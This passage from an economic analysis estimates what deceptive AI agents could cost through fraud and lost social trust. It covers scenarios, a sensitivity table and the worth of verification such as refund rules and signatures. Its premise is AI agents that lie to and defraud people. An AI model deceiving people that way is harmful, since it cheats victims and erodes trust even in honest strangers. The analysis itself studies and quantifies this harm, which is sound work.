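The other costs add 0.4% of income to every row, minus the overlap. If only victims lose trust, the slow effect on growth is about as large as these other costs. If suspicion spreads to everyone, the effect on growth is 3 to 16 times as large as the other costs and could reach $2 trillion a year in today's money. Roth's curve gets steeper as trust falls, so on that estimate an 11-point drop from 34% would cost about 5% of income rather than 3.3%.

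An 11-point fall in trust over ten years would nearly equal the US decline over 46 years. Trust had no comparable fall while email fraud and robocalls spread, and AI agents lack the Stasi's power to punish, so a fall that large seems unlikely. But even a small chance of it matters, because a 5% chance of losing 3.3% of income is an expected loss of 0.17%, or $50 billion a year.

### Which assumption matters most

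The estimates depend most on whether people who were never cheated also lose trust. At the top of their ranges, the second and third scenarios have almost the same loss of trust per affected person, about 11 points. Average trust falls eight times as far in the third scenario only because it affects everyone instead of 12% of adults.

| Assumption | Range | How much it changes the fourth cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
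| Who loses trust | Victims only (12% of adults) or everyone | 8 times |
| Trust lost per victim | 3 to 11 points | About 4 times |
| How long victims' trust stays low | 6 months to 2 years | 4 times |
| Share of adults cheated each year | 6% to 19% | 3 times |
| Income lost per point of trust | 0.3% to 0.6% | 2 times, or down to nothing |

The table's range for income per point is narrow only because it excludes zero. If trust has no effect on growth in rich countries, losing it would not lower income there, whatever the other assumptions, and deceptive agents would cost only what they take from victims and what people spend or give up to avoid them. Better growth studies could reduce this uncertainty, but an experiment on whether a lying agent makes people distrust humans would do more to show which scenario is realistic.

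### How verification changes the cost

Verification has a modest effect if distrust remains limited to AI or to victims. Britain's refund rules cut the value of scams by about a fifth, and banks' extra spending was roughly two-thirds of the amount saved. If similar rules were as effective against the extra $68 billion of fraud, they would prevent about $14 billion of losses and cost about $9 billion to run.

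They would also protect some trust. The number of British scam payments fell by only about an eighth, and trust depends more on how many people are cheated than on how much they lose. In the scenario where only victims lose trust, cutting the number of victims by an eighth would reduce the fall in trust from 1.4 points to 1.2 at the top of the range. At 0.3% of income per point, the difference is worth about $16 billion a year after ten years, or about $3 billion at the bottom of the range. The benefit to trust could exceed the net saving on fraud, although it is much less certain.

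Verification would be worth far more if it stopped suspicion from spreading to honest people. If it halved a 5% chance of an 11-point fall in trust, the expected saving would be about $25 billion a year. No one has tested whether labels or signatures have this effect. They seem most likely to work if people can use them to tell honest strangers from dishonest ones.

Good institutions may also raise growth by building trust. In Zak and Knack's data, countries where businesses could rely on contracts grew faster, but about 60% of that advantage disappeared after controlling for trust. Zak and Knack say they can't tell from their data whether reliable contracts made people more trusting or trusting societies found it easier to build good courts.

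Checks that take up people's time can easily cost more than they save. If every American adult spent one more minute a day proving they were human, the lost time would cost $32 billion a year, more than twice the fraud that British-style refunds would prevent. A signature that a phone checks automatically avoids most of that cost.
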